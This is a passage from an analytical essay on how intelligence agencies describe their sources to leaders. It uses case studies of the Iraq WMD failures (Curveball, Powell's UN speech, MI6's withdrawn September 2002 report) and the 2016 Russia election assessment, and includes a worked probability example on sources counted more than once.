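> The army is probably preparing to move missile launchers to the northern border this month. An official with indirect access, whose earlier reporting has mostly proved accurate, expects the move (note 1). Satellite photographs show empty rail wagons near the launchers' base (note 2), and in an intercepted call, a quartermaster ordered extra rations for a northern garrison (note 3).
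>
> Sourcing: This judgment depends mainly on the official. The photographs and the intercepted call fit the official's account, but would also fit a routine exercise. We have no reporting from the missile units themselves.
>
> Note 1: Top Secret. CIA, report 0417, "Army to Move Launchers North", 2 March, page 1. Information used: Top Secret. Whole report: Top Secret.

Notes 2 and 3 would follow the same pattern. A reduced version for officials outside the compartment might read:

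> The army is probably preparing to move missile launchers to the northern border this month. This judgment depends mainly on one source with indirect access. Other reporting is consistent with it.
>
> Note 1: Report 0417.

The public version would be a single sentence:

> The army is probably preparing to move missile launchers to the northern border this month.

| Question | Full version | Reduced version | Public version |
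|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the move? | Probable | Probable | Probable |
| What does the judgment mainly rest on? | An official with indirect access and a fairly good record | One source with indirect access | No answer |
| What else could explain the evidence? | A routine exercise | No answer | No answer |
| What is missing? | Reporting from the missile units | No answer | No answer |
| Where is the main raw report? | Agency, number, title and date | Number only | No answer |
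| How did the official hear of the move, and why is he talking? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The reduced version is still quite useful. The reader learns nothing about photographs or intercepted calls, but does learn that the case relies on one person who may be passing on hearsay. An analyst who left out the summary but kept all three endnotes would have followed ICD 206 but told the reader less about that weakness.

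Even with the full version, a reader can't answer the last question in the table, because the reports officer removed those details before the analyst saw the report. Someone would have to ask the CIA officer who met the official.

### Sourcing in the President's Daily Brief

A president is entitled to the full version, but it is unclear from the public record whether the President's Daily Brief includes it. ICD 206 does not mention the brief, and the list of products the directive covers appears not to be public. ICD 203 applies to every analytic product, which on its face includes the brief. Treverton says one of the brief's lasting features is that an item should "display and be faithful to" its intelligence sources, but doesn't describe how this is done on the page.

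One article from the book, for example, is dated 14 September 2016, headed "For the President" and concerns cyber threats to that year's American election. ODNI (2025) released it in July 2025. Its last line names the Department of Homeland Security as the author and lists public sources and six bodies that supplied reporting, including the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. The article attributes the news that hackers had got into voter databases in Arizona and Illinois to the FBI and an organisation that helps state governments with cyber security. The released text has no numbered endnotes or summary of how strong the evidence was.

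The closing line told President Obama whose reports the article used, which is not quite any of the four things a reader might want. He could have worked out which agencies to call, but not which report mattered most or how good it was. The published version is weak evidence of what his copy contained, because agencies have to remove sourcing before they publish, and the original may have had endnotes that the public can't see.

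Agencies clearly record where the material in the brief comes from. *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026), a U.S. Intelligence Community fact sheet defending the surveillance law known as Section 702, states that 63 per cent of the brief's articles in 2025 contained information the NSA had reported under that law. Agencies could not have calculated that figure without tracing articles to their sources. It does not show whether the president can see the same record while reading.

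The briefer's notes may fill some of the gap, and Treverton says briefers often brought other documents too. Dick Cheney, as secretary of defense under George H. W. Bush, sometimes received special reports in his car along with the book. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, found it important to have both the document and the briefer, though no briefer could be an expert on everything. Public accounts don't show whether the notes routinely include source descriptions or the numbers of raw reports. A briefer could answer most of the questions in the table with the full version of the launcher item, but very few with only the president's page.

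At least once, a president apparently learned nothing about an important source. In May 2017, after President Trump shared classified intelligence with Russian officials, his national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, told reporters that Trump "wasn't briefed on the source or method", according to the Washington Examiner's *McMaster Meets the Press*. McMaster was defending Trump against the charge of exposing a source, so he had a reason to stress how little Trump knew. If he was right, the case supports the sceptic's description of what leaders see. It also shows that source information can help a leader protect the source as well as judge whether a report is true, since a president who doesn't know where intelligence came from can hardly tell what would endanger the source.

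### Whether agencies comply and leaders look

ICD 203 requires every agency to check its products against the standards and report to ODNI each year. ODNI also runs reviews across the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. Those findings would be the best evidence of how often an assessment describes its sources properly, but no figures appear to be public. DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, reported in June that ODNI's acting director had removed roughly 50 staff in less than a week, but it is unclear whether any of them worked on these reviews.

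The most detailed public evidence concerns a single document, the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election that the agencies finished that December. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered a review of it in 2025. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) counted 173 reports from the CIA, the NSA and the FBI among the assessment's sources, along with 74 citations of public material. The most secret version of the assessment included a note on scope and sourcing that set out the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence and explained which sources mattered most. The reviewers judged that this note met ICD 203. They also praised how the assessment attributed information, identified gaps and stated confidence, and thought its rigour "exceeded that of most IC assessments".

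The sourcing was least clear for the most disputed judgment, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The only report the assessment emphasised in support of it was a highly classified one from the CIA. The reviewers did not question that report's quality, but they thought the authors should probably have been clearer about the uncertain way in which its information on Putin's intentions had come to light. One clause in the report was so ambiguous that, according to a senior operations officer, "five people read it five ways". The assessment also cited part of another credible report but omitted a part that conflicted with the judgment. Readers could not have learned any of this by counting the citations. The public version gave the same conclusions without the full supporting information, so its readers could tell even less about the sourcing.

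The subject is politically charged, and Ratcliffe serves the president the disputed judgment was about. In an earlier inquiry, the Senate Intelligence Committee was more favourable and found that the assessment properly represented the intelligence the agencies had collected. The two findings are compatible, because an assessment can represent a large body of evidence fairly and still be unclear about the one report behind its most contested sentence.

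No published study appears to have measured whether senior consumers read the notes, and the testimony that exists is indirect. Several officials told interviewers they preferred the State Department's *Morning Summary* to the president's book because it was edgier and had more of a point of view, even though their copies carried no list of sources. Treverton also records a worry that stricter sourcing after the Iraq failure would make the brief more of a collection of snapshots and filter out the analysts' expert views. When an item has to fit on a single page, each line about a source also leaves less room for the reasoning.

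This suggests that some leaders can do without citations, though they may still care how good the evidence is. Besides complaining about missing steps, Bolten recalled George W. Bush's frustration that items did not always separate knowledge from guesswork and opinion. ODNI has required roughly that separation since at least 2015, but Bolten was describing Bush's second term, so we can't judge from his complaint how well agencies follow the present rule. His remedy, however, was for analysts to admit in the text when they had only one small piece of evidence. In effect, he was asking for a short source summary statement, which ICD 206 still leaves optional.

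## Iraq's weapons: reports that looked independent and were not

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded five months later, and its search teams found no stockpiles and no active programmes. This case is the strongest evidence for the sceptic's second premise, that leaders seldom get past the rules that hide sources. Investigators later read the secret files and interviewed hundreds of officials, so we know unusually well who knew what about the sources. We also know that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent several days before the war asking about the basis for the intelligence he was about to present to the United Nations.

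President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The commission found no sign that analysts had distorted their judgments under political pressure. The analysts believed what they wrote, but did not make clear how little evidence they had.

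### What the President's Daily Brief left out

The commission read a limited selection of articles on Iraq from the President's Daily Brief. The White House refused to show any to the Senate, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, is therefore the best public evidence of what Bush could learn about sources from the brief.

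He could learn very little about the sources. Writers credited claims to several sources without making clear that the claims relied very heavily on one. They often gave no sign that a judgment was uncertain, and some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath. Short items on the same subject, morning after morning, also looked like growing confirmation even when they all came from one source.

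Readers' questions could make this worse. When a senior reader asked a briefer a follow-up question, the answer typically went out as another item in the same format. So one official with an intense interest in Iraq could prompt many new papers, and other readers might take their number as a measure of how much the agencies had found.

The commission also found that the president's book used information from a known fabricator months after the agencies had issued a warning about him. The commission doesn't identify him there, but the description fits an Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, brought to the attention of the Pentagon's DIA in early 2002. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories for germ weapons so that inspectors would not find them. The CIA and a foreign service soon concluded that he was making things up. In May 2002 the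 DIA's human intelligence branch, the Defense HUMINT Service, issued a notice to that effect, and senior policymakers learned that he was unreliable.

But the service did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it in the computer system. An analyst who came across the report had to remember the notice and realise that both concerned the same man, which was not always obvious from the report. By July 2002 his claim was back in finished assessments, and it later appeared in the October estimate. Leaders had been warned about this source once, but then received his information again without the warning.

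### The source called Curveball

Most of the evidence for the mobile laboratories came from another source, an Iraqi code-named Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how he arrived in Munich in November 1999, asked for asylum and told German intelligence about secret weapons plants he said he had worked on as a chemical engineer. The Germans passed his account to the Defense HUMINT Service, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

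The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball, claiming that he refused to speak to Americans. The Defense HUMINT Service did not try to check him either. One of its officials told the commission that the service was merely a "conduit" and that analysts had to decide whether to believe him. Analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but they could not establish from their desks whether he had been where he said he was.

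The agencies nevertheless became steadily more certain. In December 2000 they attributed the claim to "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm that Iraq had made any biological agents. In October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. A year later the agencies stated in the estimate, with "high confidence", that Iraq had biological weapons, and they attributed the reports of mobile laboratories to multiple sources. According to the commission, the other sources had supplied one report each. Secrecy can't explain why the agencies dropped the words "single source", since they had printed them two years earlier.

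The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they were vouching for him.

Some people in the CIA already had reasons to doubt Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department employee on loan to the agency met him during a medical evaluation meant to show whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive. Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the Germans described him in messages as "out of control", and for a time they could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of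 fabricators.

Satellite photographs also cast doubt on Curveball's account. They showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used at one site. CIA analysts set this evidence aside, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying satellite photographs.

These analysts worked in WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence. They had seen the messages about Curveball's behaviour because their main specialist on Iraqi biological weapons was on good terms with the operations officers who received them. Analysts at other agencies had not seen the messages. At the meeting to agree the text of the October estimate, the participants did not know how heavily the biological weapons section relied on Curveball, or that another of its sources was a known fabricator.

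The most serious warning came over lunch in early autumn 2002, when Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, asked a German intelligence representative for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny this if asked officially. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later wrote in a memoir that the German denied using the word "fabricator" and recalled saying only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

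Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He knew the source was doubtful but didn't realize how much depended on the source. The WINPAC analysts did, and they had heard many of the doubts, but they believed the source.

An executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, invited the two sides to meet on 19 December 2002. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. She said his reporting had improved suspiciously over time and had tailed off once he had the equivalent of a green card. She also said the evidence that seemed to support him showed only that he had been to certain places, not that anyone made weapons there. A WINPAC analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source.

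The assistant sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. He understood what was at stake, and told the commission that without Curveball the agencies had little beyond one other human source. Yet he began his written summary by stating that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and mentioned only near the end that the Germans might be changing their minds. Henoch recalled taking her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of operations, who told her that analysts should make such judgments. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but agreed that he would have said that.

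The CIA could not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the wall. He claimed to have witnessed a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers at a weapons plant, but travel records had already shown that he was out of Iraq that year. The CIA concluded that he had invented his reports, probably to win permanent asylum.

### Powell asks what stands behind the speech

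Powell's speech to the United Nations grew out of a CIA draft that the White House had requested in December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq*, Vice President Cheney's office also sent the speechwriters more than 40 pages setting out the case it wanted Powell to make. From 29 January 2003, Powell and his staff went through the material item by item in a conference room at CIA headquarters, with Tenet, McLaughlin and the agency's specialists on hand. This gave Powell far more access to the people behind an assessment than a president usually gets from a morning briefing.

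Powell wanted corroboration for everything in his UN speech. A State Department official told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that nothing from a single source went in, but a CIA analyst and a CIA official who were involved said they had not heard of a rule against single-source material. The State Department's intelligence bureau marked 38 items in one draft as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or changed 28. CIA analysts recalled cutting other items because each came from a single raw report that nobody could confirm.

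So Powell did learn about the sourcing behind the finished text, and what he learned changed the speech. This counts against the sceptic, because it shows that a senior consumer who insisted on knowing could find out that a claim was weak, at least when someone present thought it was.

The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories survived because it seemed to pass the test. Powell told the Security Council about four human sources. The first was Curveball, whom he described as an eyewitness. The second was a civil engineer who had provided one report in June 2001 and retracted it after the war. The third was a source whose identity a foreign service would not reveal to the Americans. The fourth was the major whom the DIA had declared a fabricator nine months earlier.

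A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the preparatory meetings, on 2 and 3 February. He was the only person there who could have exposed the major, but he did not speak up because he did not realise that the draft speech and the notice referred to the same man. He had not seen the speech before he arrived, and its wording, which protected the major's identity, did not indicate that the DIA had supplied the source.

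The Defense Department employee who had met Curveball also received a draft. On 4 February, the day before the speech, he emailed the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force with concerns about the sources. He thought he was still the only American official to have met Curveball, and he questioned making Curveball the "backbone" of the case. He also wrote that the major had been deemed a fabricator.

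The deputy chief invited him to talk it over, but replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The deputy chief later told the Senate that he had got the idea that war was inevitable from newspapers, and that he had been trying to calm a friend. He had heard these objections many times and assumed that the analysts had dealt with them. He took the remark about a fabricator for exaggeration, and the warning went no further.

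It is less certain what reached the top of the CIA. Drumheller said he told McLaughlin about Curveball in person, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, and found it inconceivable that he would have let the material through after such a warning. Henoch and Pavitt supported Drumheller's account, but both had heard about the conversation from him, so they are not independent witnesses to what McLaughlin was told. Their support does make it less likely that Drumheller invented the story after the war. Drumheller also said he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet agreed they had spoken but denied that Curveball came up.

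The commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, though perhaps not the full details. The criticism had grown milder whenever someone wrote it down or passed it up the hierarchy. McLaughlin recalled asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts. Neither inquiry quotes a question from Powell specifically about the laboratories, so it is hard to say how much he asked about them.

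Other parts of the speech had similar weaknesses. Powell cited "sources" for a claim that an Iraqi missile brigade was hiding germ warheads among palm trees, but the agencies could give the Senate only one human report to support it. He also said a human source had confirmed that chemical weapons were being moved at a depot when satellites photographed it. But the photographs were taken in the spring of 2002, and the human report covered August to November. If Powell had asked for the two dates, he could have seen the problem without learning anything about the source's identity.

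### What kept the doubts back

| Person | Knew of serious doubts? | Knew how much depended on the source? | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drumheller | Yes, about Curveball | Only from late January 2003 | Says he warned McLaughlin and Tenet, who deny it |
| WINPAC analyst | Yes, about Curveball | Yes | Vouched for him |
| McLaughlin's assistant | Yes, about Curveball | Yes | Deferred to the analyst |
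| Employee who met Curveball | Yes, about Curveball and the major | Yes, after reading the draft | Emailed a colleague |
| DIA official at the meetings | Yes, about the major | No | Did not recognise him in the draft |
| Powell | Apparently not | Apparently not | Used all four sources |

Secrecy did much of its damage early. German secrecy kept American interviewers away from Curveball for four years, and the frankest German warning about him came with a promise to deny it. The CIA did not share its operational messages about him with analysts elsewhere. Its own compartments also kept its analysts from spotting another bad source. In 2002 this source was reporting on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, which Iraq kept so strictly apart that nobody was likely to know about all of them. Each CIA analyst saw only the reports on his or her own subject, so none of them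 noticed. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA was still hiding too much about human sources from analysts who needed to know. CIA officials could not be sure that they had found all the restricted reports the committee wanted.

By the time Powell reached the conference room, however, secrecy rules were not the main obstacle. He was cleared to hear about Curveball, and in the commission's account of those weeks, nobody cites a classification marking or compartment to keep the doubts from him. The major's claims got through because of careless record-keeping and a vague source description. Curveball's got through because the people regarded as experts on him believed him, and their managers left the decision to them. In *Case Study*, the commission says that CIA operations officers did share damaging details with the agency's analysts, whose belief "remained unshaken".

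This makes the second premise a weaker explanation, though it still describes what happened. Powell did not learn the truth about Curveball, the most important source in his speech, but giving him the secret files might not have been enough, because the analyst with the best access to them would have told him that Curveball was reliable.

### One source counted several times

A *hidden common source* is a single source behind several reports that readers take to be independent. Curveball was partly hidden, because the WINPAC analysts knew that most of the reports came from him but their readers did not. In other cases even the analysts could not tell, because most CIA reports did not show whether a series of them came from one person or several. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, a review by former senior intelligence officers, that the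 clandestine service too often described the same source in different ways. This may have made the source harder to identify, but it also led analysts to believe they had more corroboration than they did.

Allied services can produce the same illusion. Suppose the brother-in-law at the general staff in the invented case also tells his story about the missile launchers to a businessman, who repeats it to a friendly country's intelligence service. That service passes it to the CIA as information from "a well-connected trader". The analyst now has an official and a trader who agree, and cannot know that both got the story from the brother-in-law. The commission thought such sharing helped explain why so many Western services agreed about Iraq.

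Suppose a president thinks a claim is 20 per cent likely to be true before any reports arrive, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true and 800 are false. If a source reports 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, it reports 120 true claims and 160 false ones. After one report, the claim has a 120 in 280 chance of being true, or about 43 per cent.

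A second, independent source would report 72 of those 120 true claims and 32 of the 160 false ones, raising the probability to about 69 per cent. A third would report about 43 of the remaining true claims and 6 of the false ones, raising it to roughly 87 per cent. Multiplying odds gives the same result. Each independent report triples the odds, so three reports raise them from 1 to 4 to 6.75 to 1.

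If the second and third reports repeat the first source, they appear in all 280 cases, whether the claim is true or false. The first report multiplies the odds by 3, but the other two leave them unchanged, so the probability stays at about 43 per cent. A president who takes the three reports for independent will be fairly sure of a claim that is more likely false than true.

With the same numbers, four independent sources of equal strength would raise a 20 per cent probability to about 95 per cent, which suggests why the four sources in Powell's speech seemed safe. Without Curveball and the major, the other two were so hard to check that a report from either might be only one and a half times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability would then be 36 per cent. Nobody assigned such figures at the time, and others would give different results, but counting sources without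 checking them will lead to this kind of error.

A long record of reports from one source is some evidence of honesty if it survives checking, because a liar who gives 100 reports has many chances to contradict himself or the photographs. Curveball's record did not survive checking, but his believers explained away the wall, so having so much of his reporting to test did not help them.

British leaders relied on similarly few sources. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war, quotes a 2004 review led by Lord Butler, which examined the reports from human sources that had materially influenced British assessments of Iraqi deception and concealment. More than 80 per cent of them came from two principal sources, one of which produced two-thirds of the reports.

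British intelligence believed that both sources were reliable on other subjects, and the review thought this would have encouraged it to trust them on concealment too. After the war, doubts emerged about the source that had supplied fewer reports. These doubts were separate from the problems with the British reports of September 2002. Those reports came from a source whose intelligence MI6, the foreign intelligence service, withdrew in July 2003. The source that had supplied more reports did not come under the same suspicion, so this was not a repeat of the Curveball case. But a minister who saw 30 reports and assumed they came from 30 witnesses would have been badly mistaken.

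Confidence in one judgment could also raise confidence in another. A senior American analyst of chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports pushed them back from that view, because they thought a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader who saw both the biological and chemical judgments would naturally have taken each as support for the other, without suspecting that Curveball had influenced both.

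A change in how intelligence is collected can also be the common cause behind reports that look independent. From March 2002 analysts saw more tanker trucks at Iraqi weapons depots, which they took as a sign of renewed chemical weapons production. That same month, American satellites had begun photographing many more of these sites. Some of the depots had no earlier run of photographs to compare with, so the apparent increase may have come partly from the satellites' new schedule. The pictures were genuine, but their number reflected American collection as much as Iraqi activity, and some analysts had not been told how much the schedule had changed.

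To avoid these mistakes, a leader would need to know that three reports came from one source, or that the number of photographs rose when satellite coverage increased. The leader can learn this only from someone who knows it. The WINPAC analyst could have told Powell how few sources had described the laboratories, but analysts working from CIA reports often could not have said how many people the information came from, and might have given a wrong number in good faith.

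The WMD Commission advised Bush to accept no important assessment without "sharp questioning" about how the agencies had reached it. Powell's experience suggests that the advice is sound but incomplete. His questions worked when the people answering had doubts of their own, and failed when they were sure of themselves or did not know where a report had come from. Leaders were badly placed to judge sources long before AI, as the sceptic maintains, but so were many of the analysts on whom the sceptic's critics rely. After the war, the National Intelligence Council began involving the CIA's operations officers and the Defense HUMINT Service in drafting estimates from the start, and required agencies to verify that their own sources were reliable. Those changes would at least have involved someone like Henoch before the estimate was finished.

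## When leaders see sources that analysts cannot

Colin Powell never heard the doubts about Curveball, although people several levels below him knew of them. In the first two premises, the sceptic assumes that this is the normal pattern and that agencies know about the sources while leaders do not. But an agency that wants to protect a source can also limit a report to ministers and their closest officials, so that the specialists who could judge it do not see it. This happened in London in September 2002 and, in a milder form, in Washington in 2016.

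### The British report of 11 September 2002

While the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons, MI6 issued a report from a new source. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the report stated that Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents, that senior employees were working seven days a week, and that the regime had built more plants than it had trusted staff to run. It also stated that about two weeks earlier, the factories had received orders to stop work, decontaminate the machinery and store the remaining material before UN inspectors arrived.

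MI6 described the informant as "a new source on trial with direct access". It did not make clear that its officers were dealing only with an intermediary, who claimed to be passing on what an official in the weapons programme had told him.

Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, personally approved the list of about a dozen readers. They included the private secretaries of the foreign and defence secretaries, senior officials in both departments, and Sir David Manning, Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser. Another was John Scarlett, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees British assessments and was responsible for the dossier. The list left out the heads of the other two intelligence agencies, as well as the chief of defence intelligence and his deputy.

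Blair learned more than the written report contained. On 12 September, Dearlove and a colleague briefed him in person, because Manning had asked for something to give the prime minister more of a flavour of events on the ground. According to MI6's file note, they did not name the source but described his background, his access and his relationship with the sub-source, the official he claimed to be quoting. So Blair apparently knew that the information had come through an intermediary, which the report's other readers could not tell from its wording.

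Accounts of the tone of this briefing differ. Dearlove later said he had stressed the source's potential importance but also told Blair that the case was "developmental" and the source unproven. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, who was in the room, wrote in his diary that the MI6 officers "were confident this stuff was real". Both accounts could be true. The day before, Dearlove had told Scarlett that MI6 was on the edge of a significant breakthrough and expected more material within weeks, including a "CD with everything in it", which never came.

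Blair therefore had a fuller description of the source than most readers of intelligence get, and according to Dearlove it included the most important warning. His case is a clear exception to the sceptic's first premise.

### The specialists who had to take it on trust

Britain's specialists in chemical and biological weapons worked for the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), in a branch headed by Brian Jones. On 17 September a member of the DIS commented on the draft dossier. The DIS wanted to change the statement that Iraq "has continued to produce" chemical agents to "has probably". The DIS also called the word "confirms", used elsewhere in the draft, "totally inappropriate".

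The drafters met that morning, and nobody took minutes. An MI6 representative told the DIS officials that very sensitive new intelligence supported the wording, and that very few people would see it. After that, each senior person seems to have relied on someone else. Scarlett believed that the DIS had been shown the report. Jones's director, Paul Roper, had not read it, but an MI6 officer told him by telephone that it contained evidence of renewed production. Roper also recalled being assured that the chief of defence intelligence, Joe French, and his deputy, Tony Cragg, had seen it, but Cragg had not. French said he had seen it, although he was not on the distribution list. He received no briefing on it and expected that his experts would at least know the background.

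On 19 September Jones put his reservations in writing. The foreword drafted for Blair stated that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. On 20 September Jones's chemical warfare expert objected in writing that the intelligence available to him had not established this. Cragg read Jones's minute after the working day. He took it to mean that Jones had not seen the secret report but agreed that the dossier was probably right, so he did not raise it with Scarlett.

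The government published the dossier on 24 September with the stronger wording. Dearlove has always maintained that it contained no material from the new source, but Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that the report "did famously influence" the text. An MI6 officer's note from April 2003 suggests how both men could be nearly right. The officer wrote that nobody had published the report's details, but that it had assured the drafters that production had continued. This is arguably worse than using the report openly, because outside experts could not examine a report whose only effect on the dossier was to make its wording more certain.

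### What the specialists might have caught

The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, found that it was wrong to keep the report from the DIS experts. The Iraq Inquiry quotes and endorses this finding. Withholding the report made the dossier's judgment on chemical weapons production stronger than the intelligence justified, and deprived MI6 of expertise that would have helped it assess its own source. The review thought any obstacles to letting the experts read the report could have been overcome.

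The most embarrassing flaw was in a second report from the same source, which MI6 issued on 23 September, too late to affect the dossier. It described nerve agents in "linked hollow glass spheres", and one recipient pointed out the resemblance to a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*. Noticing this required no knowledge of chemistry. The Inquiry found no evidence that MI6 told the report's other original readers about the resemblance before it reissued the material the following April.

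The DIS could have tested the first report against what it already knew. Jones's branch had no evidence of recent weapons tests or field trials, and his chemical warfare expert had seen no sign that Iraq had resumed production since the 1991 Gulf War. The analysts could have asked why factories working seven days a week had left so few other traces, and who had spoken to the official inside the programme.

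But they might not have exposed the source. Jones himself thought Iraq probably had such weapons, and technical experts inside MI6 had provisionally judged the report fit to issue. More likely, the DIS would have got "has probably" into the dossier, as it had asked. The change would have been modest, but the Inquiry found that the dossier's judgments on production became the baseline for later advice to ministers.

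### Who heard that the report was false

MI6 began to doubt the source by December 2002, and by mid-February 2003 it had learned that he had been lying for some time. It did not tell Blair's office before the invasion in March. On 3 April it reissued an edited version of the two reports, which now mentioned *The Rock*, to a wider group that included the DIS but not the original senior readers. In June, MI6 officers finally met the supposed sub-source, who denied providing any of the material, and MI6 concluded that its source had made it up.

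MI6 withdrew the reports on 29 July 2003. The head of MI6 had thought the original report important enough to explain to Blair in person, but left the correction to the usual paperwork. One MI6 officer told the Inquiry that withdrawal notices are "not the sort of thing ministers get up early to read". MI6 sent the notice to the offices of the foreign and defence secretaries but not to Blair's, and Blair learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler Review.

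Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee also saw the restricted intelligence. In September 2003 it reported that it understood why the chief of defence intelligence and the Joint Intelligence Committee took the view they did. It did not mention that MI6 had withdrawn the reports, although Dearlove had apparently told it about the withdrawal in July.

Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that in the middle of a crisis MI6 could not hold back something potentially so important. An MI6 colleague thought he was right to tell Blair, and the Inquiry found his wish to protect the source understandable. But it concluded that his personal intervention added weight to a report that nobody had properly evaluated. Another MI6 officer, who reviewed the case in 2004, said that when senior people "reach down into the machinery", they cut out expertise and may disable the challenge that normally comes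 from below.

### The 2016 election assessment

In July 2016 the CIA obtained a highly sensitive report on Vladimir Putin's intentions towards the American election. The agency's director, John Brennan, tightly restricted access to it, even within the CIA. He also set up a small group called the Fusion Cell (the name is unrelated to AI) to study Russian interference using the most secret material. The House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) gives the group's size as 15 people.

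On the eve of the election, Brennan sent President Obama a Fusion Cell memo summarising this material, according to RealClearInvestigations' *How Obama Admin Turned Unverifiable Report Into Russiagate Dynamite* (2025), which draws on a report by the committee's Republican majority. It is unclear whether Obama also read the raw report, but he had the summary about six weeks before most people working on the formal assessment learned what the compartment held.

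The CIA found in its 2025 review that most of those people gained access on 19 December, at the only meeting held to agree the draft in person. The authors had less than a week to write the assessment, and the other agencies had less than two days to comment formally before the CIA began its own review. Some important CIA analysts and managers were not cleared for the most controversial parts and saw portions of the draft out of context. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which would normally have taken part, had no role. After the meeting, the director of the NSA wrote to Brennan that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had been given.

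Even this brief access changed the assessment. The draft had grouped three Russian aims together with high confidence: to undermine faith in American democracy, to damage Hillary Clinton, and to help Donald Trump win. The NSA and a few other participants objected that the third aim had few sources and no corroboration. The drafters then made it a separate judgment. The CIA and FBI kept high confidence in it, while the NSA chose moderate confidence, which the reviewers thought was closer to the agencies' own standards. Analysts who had only just seen the evidence or begun to study it had helped correct a real problem. The reviewers believed earlier and wider access would almost certainly have led to more robust debate, though they noted that the few people with access had already argued about the judgment at length.

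An unnamed analyst in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) could not accept that Russia had a decisive preference for Trump. The analyst recalled a superior saying "you need to trust me on this" and mentioning reports the analyst was not allowed to see. The Federalist's *Clapper Crew Threatened Whistleblower Who Refused to Sign Off* (2025) adds that the superior said, "if you saw it, you would agree." This account needs some caution because the analyst wrote it down in March 2023, more than six years after the conversation, and ODNI published it while attacking the assessment. Still, the superior's assurance was much like the one the DIS specialists received in London.

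The most secret version of the assessment, prepared for the president, had an annex that less secret versions left out, and those extra pages were among the weakest in the assessment. The FBI had insisted on including the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified reports about Trump and Russia. The agency heads settled on a two-page summary in the annex, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. An official told the committee that there had been no "visibility" into the people behind the dossier's claims. The two leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia also objected, but Brennan overruled them.

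### Where the American accounts conflict

The disagreement is mostly about one clause. The House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment* (2025) disputes the judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump. Republican staff began the report in 2017, and the government declassified it in July 2025. emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a hostile commentary, points out that the report's first finding is that most of the assessment's other judgments were sound. The clause, which The Washington Stand quotes from the House report, refers to Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". That could mean that Putin wanted Trump to win, or that he expected it and was planning accordingly. The Republican staff argued that if Brennan had misread the clause, no other intelligence supported the judgment.

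The CIA reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and found that it best fitted the interpretation in the assessment. They thought the agency had been too confident in that one judgment, but called the assessment as a whole defensible. Officials in President Trump's second administration have publicly made a far more serious charge. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) accuses the Obama administration of manufacturing the assessment.

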